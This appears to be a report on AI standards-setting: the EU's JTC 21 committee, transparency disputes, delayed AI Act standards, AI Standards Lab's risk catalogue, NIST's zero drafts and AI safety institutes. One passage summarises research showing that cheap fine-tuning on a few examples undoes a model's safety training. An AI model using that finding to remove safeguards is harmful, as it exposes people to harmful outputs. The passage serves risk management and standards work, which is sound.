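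Much of this conflict could come from the word "independents". If the 29 people outside Corporate Europe Observatory's four groups were all officials or independents, they would make up 65 of the 143 members together with the academics and civil society members. Business would then go from a majority to a minority if only seven of the 24 consultants described themselves as independent. New members may also have joined between the two counts, and the people who answered the questionnaire may not be typical. Without the questionnaire's categories and response rate, the later figure is no more reliable than the LinkedIn list.

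The share of seats held by business is also only a rough guide to influence, because national bodies cast the votes. Few of these bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, and Corporate Europe Observatory looked at three that do. In the French committee, more than half the members came from industry, 18 per cent were researchers and 4 per cent came from civil society. The British committee had 89 members, of whom about a fifth were academics and two came from civil society. In the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee has agreed, but has also helped to form it.

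Very few of these people do the writing. An officer active in one national AI committee estimated that twenty people there follow the work and that "maximum five" write standards. If that is typical, a researcher with time to draft could have much more influence than one seat in 200 suggests. The small number of writers also helps explain why companies that can pay people to draft have so much influence. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit participants, even when the non-profits "mobilise everything they can".

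### The case of the quality management standard

Experts and officials can keep an unsuitable text from becoming the European standard, as a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows. Several AI companies are certified to this management standard, which a Microsoft employee had edited in the international committee, SC 42. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it for the AI Act's requirements on quality management.

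Other members objected that it dealt with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. Members also disagreed over the word "risk", which the Act uses to mean risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 uses it to mean risk to the organisation. The anonymous expert said that the ISO/IEC definition would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit, and that nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until it came up in Europe in connection with a law.

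The members agreed to go through the text line by line, following the international standard where they could and departing from it where they had to. The Commission separately concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act. This is the clearest known case of expertise making a difference in JTC 21, and it concerned a substantive question that a safety researcher would recognise. It is hard to say how much credit the experts deserve, because the companies knew the Commission could refuse the standard anyway.

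### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the Commission was allowing private organisations to write in secret what amounts to law. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry (2025/1974/MIK) on 26 September 2025.

The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards, which CEN and CENELEC's members normally sell. The group asked for similar openness during drafting, with the experts' employers, the consultants' clients, the minutes and the working documents made public. It also asked for rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's expert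 groups.

The European Commission answered that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the finished standard, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It added that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which a company that sells AI systems could not honestly do. If the same rules applied to JTC 21, the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge.

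The last point is a good reason not to copy the conflict-of-interest rule, but it isn't a reason to withhold the names of members' employers, since publishing them would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess how it might affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. The Commission's position on the minutes is also a little awkward. It told the group that the responsible department "does not receive agendas and minutes directly". But in January 2025 it had explained that the minutes go onto the internal platform after each meeting, and five officials from the AI Office unit can open the committee's folders there.

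CEN and CENELEC defended themselves in a statement attached to the Commission's reply, saying they had done more to inform the public than was customary for other standards. They cited a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The newsletter does provide news about the committee, but ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national bodies for details.

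In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission's president that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and tries to include more participants. In her letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), transparency remained the main open issue. The Court had not decided whether the public interest in finished standards extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness. The inquiry's latest public step was the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November 2026. Anjinho's request was addressed to the Commission but concerns the conduct of the organisations that write the standards, and an Ombudsman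 cannot force the Commission to comply.

More openness would help safety researchers decide whether to join. They can't easily find out whether someone with the same expertise already sits in a working group, and they can't look up how the drafters handled earlier comments on topics such as robustness testing.

### What the experts told a doctoral researcher

Interviews can get around some of this secrecy. Gornet (2025) interviewed members of JTC 21 about how they draft and negotiate standards for *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, her doctoral thesis in law and regulation at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. She wanted to know what sets Europe's approach to AI apart from its regulation of other products. Before the interviews, she analysed 436 AI ethics charters and studied how the AI Act borrows from product safety law. She wrote the thesis in November 2024 and updated it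 in March 2025, so it describes the committee before the emergency measures of autumn 2025.

She found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, because their employers can afford it. Academics and people from civil society were often frustrated, because they struggled to find the time and money. A team can divide up the meetings and the reading, while a lone academic can't attend two working groups that meet at the same time. The interviewees in Roberts and Ziosi's Oxford study described much the same imbalance in international bodies, and Corporate Europe Observatory heard about it from its own sources. Some people may have spoken to more than one of these researchers, but the agreement still makes the finding fairly solid.

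Gornet also reports that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused the engineers in JTC 21, who were used to technical questions. They also had to produce good standards quickly. She argues that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping their texts general, so the standards end up repeating the ethics charters that came before the law. She thought the committee's "AI Trustworthiness framework", which she calls the main standard for compliance, risked doing this. As a remedy, she proposes standards for particular uses of AI, where drafters can write specific requirements.

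A committee with too many general principles needs safety researchers who can turn a principle into a test. But if members chose the vague wording because they couldn't agree on anything firmer, they will disagree about a more precise test for the same reasons. Gornet's interviews are about how members experience the work, and they can't establish how often an academic's comment changes the text.

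### Missed dates

The Commission formally requested the standards on 22 May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. Pouget and colleagues trace how the expected date slipped. In August 2024 the committee's chair expected to finish by the end of 2025, and by November he was aiming for late 2025 or early 2026. In April 2025 CEN and CENELEC said that some of the work would run into 2026, and they missed the deadline at the end of that month. Missing it had no automatic consequence, because the request stayed in force. In May journalists reported an internal timeline under which most of the standards would be ready only shortly after 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to apply, and would cover only some of those duties.

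The original timetable was optimistic. It allowed 23 months for a subject on which European committees had little experience. JTC 21 did not report that all the projects for the request had reached the drafting stage until September 2024, less than eight months before the deadline. Setting a European standard takes six years on average, which the Commission now hopes to cut to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

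In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against a checklist that covers, for example, whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. The European Commission says the main problems were the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. This gives some support to Gornet's worry about general texts, though the Commission did not say whether the drafts had too little detail or too much. A revised request in June 2025 set a new delivery date of 31 August, which was hardly enough time to fix the drafts.

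In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures. They gave six late drafts to a small group of experts already active in the committee, and they allowed a standard to be published after a successful enquiry vote, without the formal vote that normally follows. The committee met in Copenhagen the next month. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission stressed that it urgently needed the "long-overdue" standards, and several were progressing, at different stages of maturity.

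By February 2026 the Commission was considering guidance to fill the gap. It did not plan to write common specifications, which the Act allows as an official substitute when standards are missing, but it left the option open in case the finished standards were inadequate.

The EU eventually postponed the law's high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The package moved the first group of duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the second from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. This gave companies at least another year to prepare and the committee more time to finish the standards.

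On 14 October 2026 the Official Journal cited EN 18286:2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The standard describes how the provider of a high-risk AI system can set up and maintain a quality management system, including how to monitor products after sale. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from 2 December, also describes it as the first standard under the Act to be cited there. The citation came almost 18 months after the original deadline but less than three and a half years after the request, which is faster than the European average.

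EN 18286 gives companies a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. That was one of ten subjects in the original request, and each of the others, such as risk management and human oversight, still needs a cited standard of its own. The remaining drafts are difficult to follow from outside the committee. The public work programme lists them, but Pouget and colleagues caution that CEN and CENELEC update it irregularly and that its future dates may differ from the committee's confidential plans.

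### Whether newcomers slowed the work

Only people who were already active were chosen for the six late drafts, which implies that new members would have slowed the work. Roberts and Ziosi heard complaints about newcomers and occasional participants that give this idea some support. But their interviews were about standards bodies generally, and they did not measure the time lost. Their study shows that newcomers can slow a committee, but not whether they did much to delay JTC 21.

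The other known causes look larger, including a 23-month deadline that newcomers did not set. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 alone delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year, and both sides included experienced members of the international committee. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed delay because they preferred to keep the work at ISO, though the group offers no proof of intent. The projects also reached the drafting stage late, and the Commission found faults ranging from the scope of individual standards to how they fitted together. Newcomers may have made some of these problems worse.

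A shortage of people can also cause delay. Pouget and colleagues report that one reason for bringing in more participants is to have enough expertise and labour to finish on time. If only a handful of people write, a newcomer who stays and takes over a chapter could save the others months, while one who attends two meetings and sends forty comments adds to their work. The burden probably depends on how long newcomers stay and whether they draft, which is a problem for researchers limited mainly by time. Testing this would require comparing the dates on which members joined with the progress of each draft, but those records are confidential.

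The October measures left little room for people who joined late. One non-profit's representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. With the same wait, someone who joined in January 2025 would have received them in October, when the small group took over the six drafts. The Oxford interviewee spoke of needing 18 months to become comfortable in the process, which for the same person would mean about July 2026. Each figure comes from one person, and another country's national body may be much quicker. But a researcher who hoped to help write those drafts needed to be working in the committee well before the deadline passed.

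A latecomer could still comment at the enquiry, but skipping the formal vote makes those comments easier to dismiss. Normally, drafters who flatly reject a country's comments risk a "no" from that country at the formal vote. Under the faster procedure, a country can vote against the draft only at the enquiry, before it knows how the drafters will respond to its comments. A researcher who has found a serious flaw therefore has to persuade the national committee to vote "no" at the enquiry, when previously a comment might have been enough.

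## Paying independent experts: AI Standards Lab and European grants

A safety researcher who joined JTC 21 late could do little about the six delayed drafts, but experts already on the committee could bring in text that other people had written. AI Standards Lab, a small organisation with remote contributors, relies on such experts. It rewrites published research on AI risks as passages that a working group can copy into a standard, so the original researchers don't have to attend meetings. The Lab's work is similar to that of a company's standards monitor, but it serves the whole field and spends more of its effort on writing.

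### Getting text into a closed committee

Koen Holtman works at the Lab and is also a Dutch expert in JTC 21. The Center for Data Innovation's *Koen Holtman* describes him as an independent AI safety researcher with a doctorate in software design who was previously a systems architect in industrial research.

In spring 2024, JTC 21's second working group planned to annex a "Risk Catalogue" to its risk management standard. The catalogue would list sources of AI risk, the harm each could cause and possible measures against it. Holtman wrote a style guide for contributors, and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that members could share it freely outside the committee. Members may not show outsiders a working draft, but they may submit text that outsiders have helped to write, so a group of researchers could use the guide to prepare an entry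 in the right form for a member to submit.

Volunteers contact the Lab through an online form and organise much of their own work. They can help with public documents or confidential contributions. A researcher with a few free evenings can therefore contribute without paying a national committee's fee or travelling to meetings. The main disadvantage is that a volunteer who can't see the draft may write an entry the committee already has. The working group was also filling its catalogue from PLOT4ai, a public library of AI threats by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá, and expected to borrow from ISO's work on the risks of medical devices.

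Open Philanthropy's *AI Standards Lab* describes a recommended grant of $200,000 to support "the development of AI standards and risk management frameworks". That is a small sum for the companies, since it falls within the salary range OpenAI advertised for a single agent standards specialist. The stated purpose includes no target, such as a number of entries for a committee to accept. Open Philanthropy recommended over three times as much, $713,000, for similar work at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an organisation that supports research on catastrophic risks. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2024), that money was for risk management frameworks and the analysis of AI standards.

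### One research finding, before and after

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, October 2024) is the Lab's main public document. This catalogue draws on more than 230 sources to describe the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them. Holtman is one of its six authors.

Experts can't assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to a paragraph copied from somebody else's article. Gipiškis and colleagues therefore wrote the catalogue's descriptions in their own words and put the text in the public domain, so anyone may copy or change it without giving credit.

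Each entry has a title, a label marking it as a risk source or a risk management measure, and a description in the style of a dictionary or introductory textbook. The descriptions explain what something is but not when a company should do it, so a committee has to add that to turn an entry into a requirement.

One entry concerns fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to suit it to a particular job. According to its one-sentence description, a company that fine-tunes a model can make it more likely to produce harmful outputs, even if the new data are harmless and widely used.

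The finding comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, a 2023 paper by Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues, who experimented on Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples designed to undo its safety training cost less than $0.20 and made the model respond to nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets also weakened the models' safety training, but less.

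The rewritten version is much easier to use. An engineer who has never read a machine-learning paper can understand it, and it doesn't depend on two models that companies have since replaced. But it leaves out the models, the measurements and the comparison with a deliberate attack, so a reader can't tell from the entry whether harmless fine-tuning is a small or large problem, or how far the result might apply to newer models.

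These details would matter to JTC 21. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model to sort job applications, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use. The standard could require the company to repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning, and could limit how much worse the results may get. The Lab's entry gives the drafters a reason to include such a requirement, but to set the limit they would need evidence like Qi and colleagues', preferably from newer models. The original researchers could read a one-sentence entry and point out what is missing in minutes, so the Lab could ask them without giving up much of the time it saves.

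New safety methods are harder to use in this way. The catalogue includes debate, in which two AI models argue over an answer that a person would struggle to check. The models take turns pointing out inconsistencies in each other's explanations, and a human or AI judge decides which is more convincing. Gipiškis and colleagues label debate "Experimental". They use the Commission's definition of the state of the art, which covers only what people in the field accept as good practice and need not include experimental research. A committee that follows this definition would have little basis for requiring debate. The Lab's method is therefore better suited to findings about how systems fail, which Gipiškis and colleagues already consider part of the state of the art, than to most unproven remedies.

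The catalogue also leaves out the decision about how much risk is acceptable, on which Article 9 of the Act depends. Gipiškis and colleagues think this is arguably the hardest step, because it takes moral as well as technical judgement. They argue that a company's safety engineers and managers should not make that judgement alone, but treat the problem as beyond the scope of their paper. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that interviewed standards experts and civil society groups, also doubted that the Act or its standards would settle the difficult questions lawmakers had left open. More entries in the catalogue would not help much, because the committee already has enough descriptions of risk and still has to decide who may judge a risk acceptable.

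### From annex to separate document

By September 2025, JTC 21 had decided to take the risk catalogue out of the risk management standard and publish it separately. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported the decision and noted that the draft had received more than 1,300 comments. One reason for the split may have been that a long annex would have given the drafters even more to agree on.

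A 2026 list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public information service on quality and standards, includes two separate projects under development: the risk management standard, prEN 18228, and a technical report containing a checklist for AI risks, which is probably the former annex under a new title. A technical report provides information and can't impose requirements or give a company the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. Unless the standard itself requires companies to use the checklist, they could comply without it.

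The separation therefore reduced the legal weight of whatever the Lab and others had contributed, but the contributions could still be useful. Gipiškis and colleagues designed their list of risk sources as a checklist, because even experienced engineers overlook things. A separate report can still serve as a checklist, and it may be easier to update than a standard that companies rely on for legal compliance.

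The Lab's public catalogue deals mainly with general-purpose AI, whereas JTC 21 is writing standards for high-risk systems. Many entries apply to both, as the job applications example shows, but someone still has to pick out those entries.

### Other non-profits with people on the committees

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has its own head of standardisation, James Gealy. He spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries, where his jobs included testing and launching spacecraft that resupply the International Space Station. According to his profile on the OECD's AI policy website, *James Gealy*, he supports the work of both JTC 21 and SC 42, in particular the European risk management standard. He is probably the closest non-profit equivalent to a company's standards staff. The profile doesn't identify a clause he wrote or changed.

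OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has an arrangement much like the Lab's. Rob van der Veer started its AI Exchange, where people discuss and write about AI security in public. According to his OWASP conference biography, he is also OWASP's official liaison to CEN and CENELEC, co-editor in JTC 21's cybersecurity working group, and lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard on the life cycle of AI systems. An editor works directly on the text, so van der Veer is better placed than most members to bring in outside material. Lead authorship is stronger evidence of influence than membership alone, although a committee must still approve the wording.

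ETUC reported in 2024 that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, had also submitted documents. ANEC wanted the committee's standard on trustworthiness to cover how often companies update software. It also asked that products be fit for reasonably foreseeable use, and that the right people do the right things at the right time throughout a product's life. Few companies would object to this, but it gives a tester very little to measure. Gornet's complaint that the drafts repeated general principles could also apply to contributions from groups outside industry.

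The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, contributed to the 2025 update of the public guide by Pouget and colleagues. Tekla Emborg, one of the institute's EU policy researchers, worked on the update with Holtman. Safety researchers can use the guide to learn the procedure before deciding whether to join.

### Which public money a safety researcher can get

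The four European organisations that can join JTC 21's work without going through a national committee receive EU funding under Annex III of Regulation 1025/2012. Each belongs to one category, such as consumers or small businesses, and needs a mandate from national organisations in at least two thirds of the member states, currently 18.

Neither a lone safety researcher nor an ordinary safety institute can qualify. An institute would need to build a network of national members and persuade the Commission that AI safety belongs under one of the four headings. It would be quicker for a researcher to offer to work as an expert for an organisation already on the list. Consumer safety and AI safety overlap enough for that to be reasonable, though the researcher would be speaking for consumers and might have to spend time on other subjects. In June 2025 the Commission asked for evidence for a revision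 of the regulation, which gave safety organisations a chance to argue for a broader list.

Fellowships suit individuals better. StandICT.eu, a project with EU research funding, has awarded them through open calls to European specialists working on standards for digital technologies, including AI. A safety researcher in Europe could apply without having to represent a group. But a fellowship lasts for a limited period and a standard can take several years, so a researcher with no other support might run out of money while the committee is still answering comments.

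In some other fields the Commission also hires private consultants to check that draft standards are suitable for use with EU law. Pouget and colleagues explain that it decided to do this assessment itself for the AI Act. This removed one way an independent expert could have been paid to review drafts.

When the Commission asked for views on the European standards system in 2023, some respondents saw no need for major changes. Many of those who did wanted more participation from outside industry, including from independent academics, and they often mentioned money as the obstacle. A grant for an independent expert can pay for work that would otherwise depend on a company's budget or someone's free time.

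### What outsiders can check

Even without confidentiality, the number of people involved would make it hard for a funder to tell whether its money changed a standard, because several people could honestly claim credit for the same sentence. In slides from November 2025, Hallensleben (2025) counted more than 1,000 experts at national level, besides those on the committee itself. The risk management draft received 1,300 comments, which would take 108 hours to discuss at five minutes each.

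An outsider can usually confirm that a person has a role on the committee, and can read the Lab's catalogue. Reports on the drafts also appear from time to time. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), for example, has a chapter on the status of the standards that begins with risk management. Such a report can show how far along a draft is, but it is little help in finding out who shaped it.

The minutes of the risk management group would be more helpful, but the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it didn't receive them directly. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission took more than three months to give this answer, from 12 May to 28 August 2025. A funder who asked the Commission for the minutes to check a grant would probably not get them either.

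Comparing the texts is more promising. Outsiders can check a standard's public enquiry draft against the Lab's catalogue and later against the published standard. They could do the same with the checklist once it appears. If whole sentences match, the committee very likely used the Lab's text, whether or not it gives credit.

Matching topics would be much weaker evidence, because the committee had PLOT4ai and other sources that cover many of the same risks. Matches on unusual risks would be the most informative. For example, the Lab's catalogue has an entry on what happens when a model's training data include the instructions given to the people who built a benchmark. If the checklist contained that risk in similar words, coincidence would be a weak explanation. Gipiškis and colleagues mostly left out measures already covered in ISO/IEC 42001 and three related standards, so any overlap in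 the remaining measures would be stronger evidence.

Finding no match would not show that the Lab had failed. Drafters may have reworded an entry during a year of comments, or the Lab may have persuaded them to remove a bad clause. Pouget and colleagues note that working groups sometimes drop controversial material to get a draft approved. A good entry could therefore have been in the draft for months before it was removed.

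Even a perfect match would not show whether someone else would have made the same point. A funder could judge this better if the Lab kept a dated record of each submission and its source, and published it after the standard came out. The committee's rules would generally allow this.

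## Written comments, early drafts and government institutes in the United States and abroad

A contribution to NIST is much easier to trace than one to JTC 21. NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes its own voluntary guidance and sends staff to standards bodies, where it is one participant among many. It often releases drafts for public comment, and the number of comments can be small. According to NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), the agency received more than 65 comments on AI standards before writing the plan and another 57 on the draft.

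### Barrett's recommendations and NIST's risk framework

Cihon wrote in 2022 that individuals could follow standards for the whole safety community, and gave Tony Barrett's work with NIST as his example. That work concerned NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and dealing with the risks of AI systems, released in January 2023. Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and colleagues wrote *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) while NIST was still drafting the framework. NIST had indicated that it needed to turn general principles about catastrophic risks into practical guidance, and Barrett and his colleagues offered text for that purpose.

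Barrett and colleagues made four main recommendations for the first version: organisations should look for unintended uses and misuses of a system, include factors that could lead to a catastrophe in their risk assessments, identify and reduce harm to human rights, and report information about risk factors, including catastrophic ones. For a later version or a supplement, they proposed a "profile" (extra guidance for a particular kind of system) on general-purpose AI.

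Three of the four are fairly easy to match to the framework. NIST wants organisations to anticipate the risks of using a system beyond its intended purpose. It counts damage to a person's civil liberties and rights among the possible harms. It also advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. The recommendation on reporting matches only loosely, because NIST asks organisations to document and communicate risks in general. The 2023 text did not include the profile on general-purpose AI. NIST published one on generative AI in July 2024, but by then an executive order required it to do so.

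These matches show that NIST and Barrett's group cared about the same subjects, but not that NIST got the ideas from the group. Misuse and human rights come up in most discussions of AI policy, and other people also commented. Catastrophic risk is a less common concern, so that match is more interesting, but NIST had already taken up the subject.

Comparing the wording would be a better test, as with the AI Standards Lab's catalogue. NIST publishes its drafts, so an outsider can more easily check each version against the dated comments that came before it.

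A passage in the framework can also influence other documents. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides from March 2026, notes that standards have explicitly referred to the framework and that NIST has mapped it onto several other frameworks and standards. But a standard can cite the framework without adopting its passages on catastrophic risks.

### How NIST prepares a zero draft

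With the framework, Barrett's group was trying to influence NIST's own guidance. In March 2025 NIST started a pilot that lets outsiders help write the first version of a formal standard. People had repeatedly told the agency that AI standards were needed quickly and required expertise from people who don't usually write standards, and it is hard for a committee to meet both needs. NIST therefore collects contributions first and turns them into a "zero draft", a text as thorough as possible that a standards body can use as a starting point.

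NIST first proposed four topics and asked the public which to prioritise and what each should cover. It chose two: the documentation of AI datasets and models, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems (TEVV), on which the Frontier Model Forum later commented. The other two were a common vocabulary for the parts of AI systems, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks. NIST may return to these if it extends the project.

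NIST then publishes an outline for each topic. Its *Extended Outline* (2025), on documentation, appeared in September. NIST considered comments for the first full draft if they arrived by 17 October, and said it would consider later ones for subsequent versions. Researchers can still question the document's scope at this stage, which is much harder once a committee has approved a project's scope.

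The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. People could comment in almost any form, including an email, a marked-up copy or a list of concerns. NIST particularly welcomed replacement text, so safety researchers could propose exact wording without joining any organisation. Organisations could also hold listening sessions, where people gave their views aloud. Every submission becomes part of the public record, and NIST may acknowledge significant contributions in the final version.

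NIST plans to send the finished text to INCITS/AI, the American mirror committee, which would have to propose it to SC 42 as a new project. SC 42 would then have to accept it. Amironesei and Dunietz have written the draft in ISO/IEC's style, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. They expect NIST to be "just one voice among many" once the text reaches the committees. NIST intends to contribute heavily at that stage but does not expect to maintain the document itself.

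The first full draft came about 16 months after the project was announced. A good zero draft could shorten the committee's work, but anyone waiting for a standard also has to wait while NIST prepares the draft. If SC 42 approved the documentation project at the start of 2027 and put it on ISO's fastest track, the standard would come out in mid-2028.

### Where the two texts stand

The documentation draft contains templates for describing datasets and models to the public, along with advice on how a company should organise the work. Amironesei and Dunietz recognise that openness has drawbacks. For example, evaluation results that help a customer decide whether a model is suitable could also help someone misuse it.

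The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes the other components of a product. If a company sells a chatbot with a separate filter that blocks questions about making weapons, it could complete the model template correctly without describing the filter. The public would then learn little about how well the whole product resists misuse.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil society group, objected to this gap. It argued that many of AI's most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The group had found several research frameworks for documenting whole systems, and it wanted NIST to acknowledge the subject's importance and commit to future work on it.

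The July draft still excludes whole systems. Amironesei and Dunietz leave them to "future work" because they consider the practices less mature and the literature too thin to support a standard. So the group got roughly the commitment it wanted, but not because NIST accepted its view of the research. Amironesei and Dunietz also say they found no principled way to include some components and leave out others, and they invite reviewers to suggest one. A safety researcher who knows how to draw a sensible boundary around a model and its safeguards could have done so by email.

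BSA (2025), which represents software companies, asked NIST for other changes. It wanted a tiered approach to documentation, protection for sensitive proprietary information, and a standard that fits existing transparency efforts. Under the July draft, companies should weigh the protection of proprietary information when deciding what to publish. As with Barrett's recommendations, this agreement is poor evidence that the comment caused the change, because the subject is so obvious.

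The testing document is further behind, and on 30 July 2026 NIST still listed only an outline for it. The zero draft will provide a general framework for planning tests and will not focus on specific methods, so a researcher who has invented a better test for dangerous capabilities can't expect to see it in the text. But the framework could affect whether a company has to explain what its tests are meant to measure and what their results can't show. Safety researchers have useful advice to offer on that.

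In August, NIST also released the TEVV-Athlon Framework, which is easy to confuse with the zero draft on testing. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method organisations can use to design their own evaluations. NIST took comments on it until 6 October. The framework is NIST guidance, so anyone who wants to influence a future SC 42 standard should check which of the two documents they are commenting on.

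### Consultation or a seat on the committee

The AI Standards Hub has tried something similar in the United Kingdom. The Alan Turing Institute, the National Physical Laboratory and BSI run it with government support, and its aims include bringing in civil society organisations and small companies. According to Roberts and Ziosi, its pilot invited a broader range of people to comment on draft standards and passed their comments to the committees. The Hub therefore consults people on drafts that committees have already begun, while NIST asks for views before a committee is involved. Passing comments on should be easier because BSI helps run the Hub and also runs the British mirror committee.

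Some civil society interviewees in the Oxford study were sceptical of both pilots, arguing that anything short of full participation would not ensure meaningful influence. Someone who only sends comments cannot answer objections in the room, trade one change for another or stop the committee from deleting an agreed sentence a year later. In the case of the documentation draft, NIST may include a researcher's point, but experts from dozens of countries can then remove it, and the researcher will not be there to defend it.

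The pilots have not produced enough results to settle the argument. Roberts and Ziosi published their study in 2025, before the first zero draft existed, so their interviewees were judging a plan. Roberts and Ziosi do not report how many comments the British pilot collected or whether a committee changed anything in response. NIST's project has produced a draft and a set of public comments, but a fair test of the objection would need a finished standard to show which suggestions SC 42 kept.

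The objection is strongest when the subject is contested. If a company thinks a test will cost it money, someone probably has to be on the committee to defend the test. The objection is weaker for technical corrections, which most members have no reason to reverse. Full members can't be sure of getting their way either, and an early comment at least arrives while the text is still easy to change.

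Researchers can also combine the two. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) says NIST may use late comments in its contributions to later standards work. If NIST's staff agree with a researcher's argument, they could then make it in the committee. Roberts and Ziosi suggest linking zero drafts more closely to the formal procedure and crediting academics for contributions much as citations do. That would at least give researchers a reason to spend time on comments.

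Organisations that want closer involvement can apply to join NIST's AI consortium. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that the consortium had brought together more than 280 organisations and that its task groups include one for the testing zero draft and another for documentation templates. NIST was selecting new members with relevant expertise on a first-come, first-served basis. The disadvantage is that this work is less open than emailed comments, which outsiders can read. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders may never find out what a member said in a task group.

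### Fort's case for government institutes

A safety researcher who comments in the evenings is at a disadvantage against a company employee who is paid to attend meetings. Governments already pay technical staff to study the risks of advanced AI at the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. These staff could take part in standards work as part of their jobs.

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that the institutes suit this work for three reasons. They employ technical experts but have the credibility of a government body. They already cooperate across borders. They can also bring together companies, academics and others in their own country, which should help them represent the public interest. She proposes three groups of countries that could write standards with the institutes' help, and scores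 each on responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise.

Responsiveness is the ability to write and revise standards as fast as AI changes. Legitimacy depends on whether a broad range of interests takes part and the relevant countries endorse the result. Expertise is the technical knowledge needed to write rules that people can apply and check.

| Who would take part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
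|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The Seoul signatories are mostly wealthy American allies, along with the EU. Fort thinks they could agree on standards quickly because they have similar values, and could later submit their text to SC 42. But China and others might reject standards they had no part in writing. Most of the institutes would also need a broader mandate and more staff. She names the UK institute as the most important of these, because it led the field in AI safety but had no formal role in standards.

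A group built around the United States and China would include the two strongest AI powers, so other countries would probably copy what they agreed on. Fort expects it to work best on rules that build trust, such as what to do after an accident. But the talks would probably take place in private, without industry, civil society or most of the world. American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies is another obstacle, and China might not want to join a forum full of American allies. Fort suggests the two countries could work alone if a larger group slowed them down.

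Within SC 42, the institutes would have the smallest role. An institute could advise its country's national standards body or get one of its experts nominated to a working group. Fort considers this the easiest option to put into practice, because the committee and its rules already exist. The committee's members are general standards organisations that mostly lack deep knowledge of AI and depend on outsiders who may come from industry. An institute could give them independent advice.

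The scores are Fort's own judgements, not measurements. The low score for expertise in SC 42 is also a little misleading, because it describes the committee before the institutes arrive, and the purpose of sending them is to raise that expertise. SC 42 is therefore more attractive to a safety researcher than the table suggests, since a few good advisers would add more there than in a group that already has plenty.

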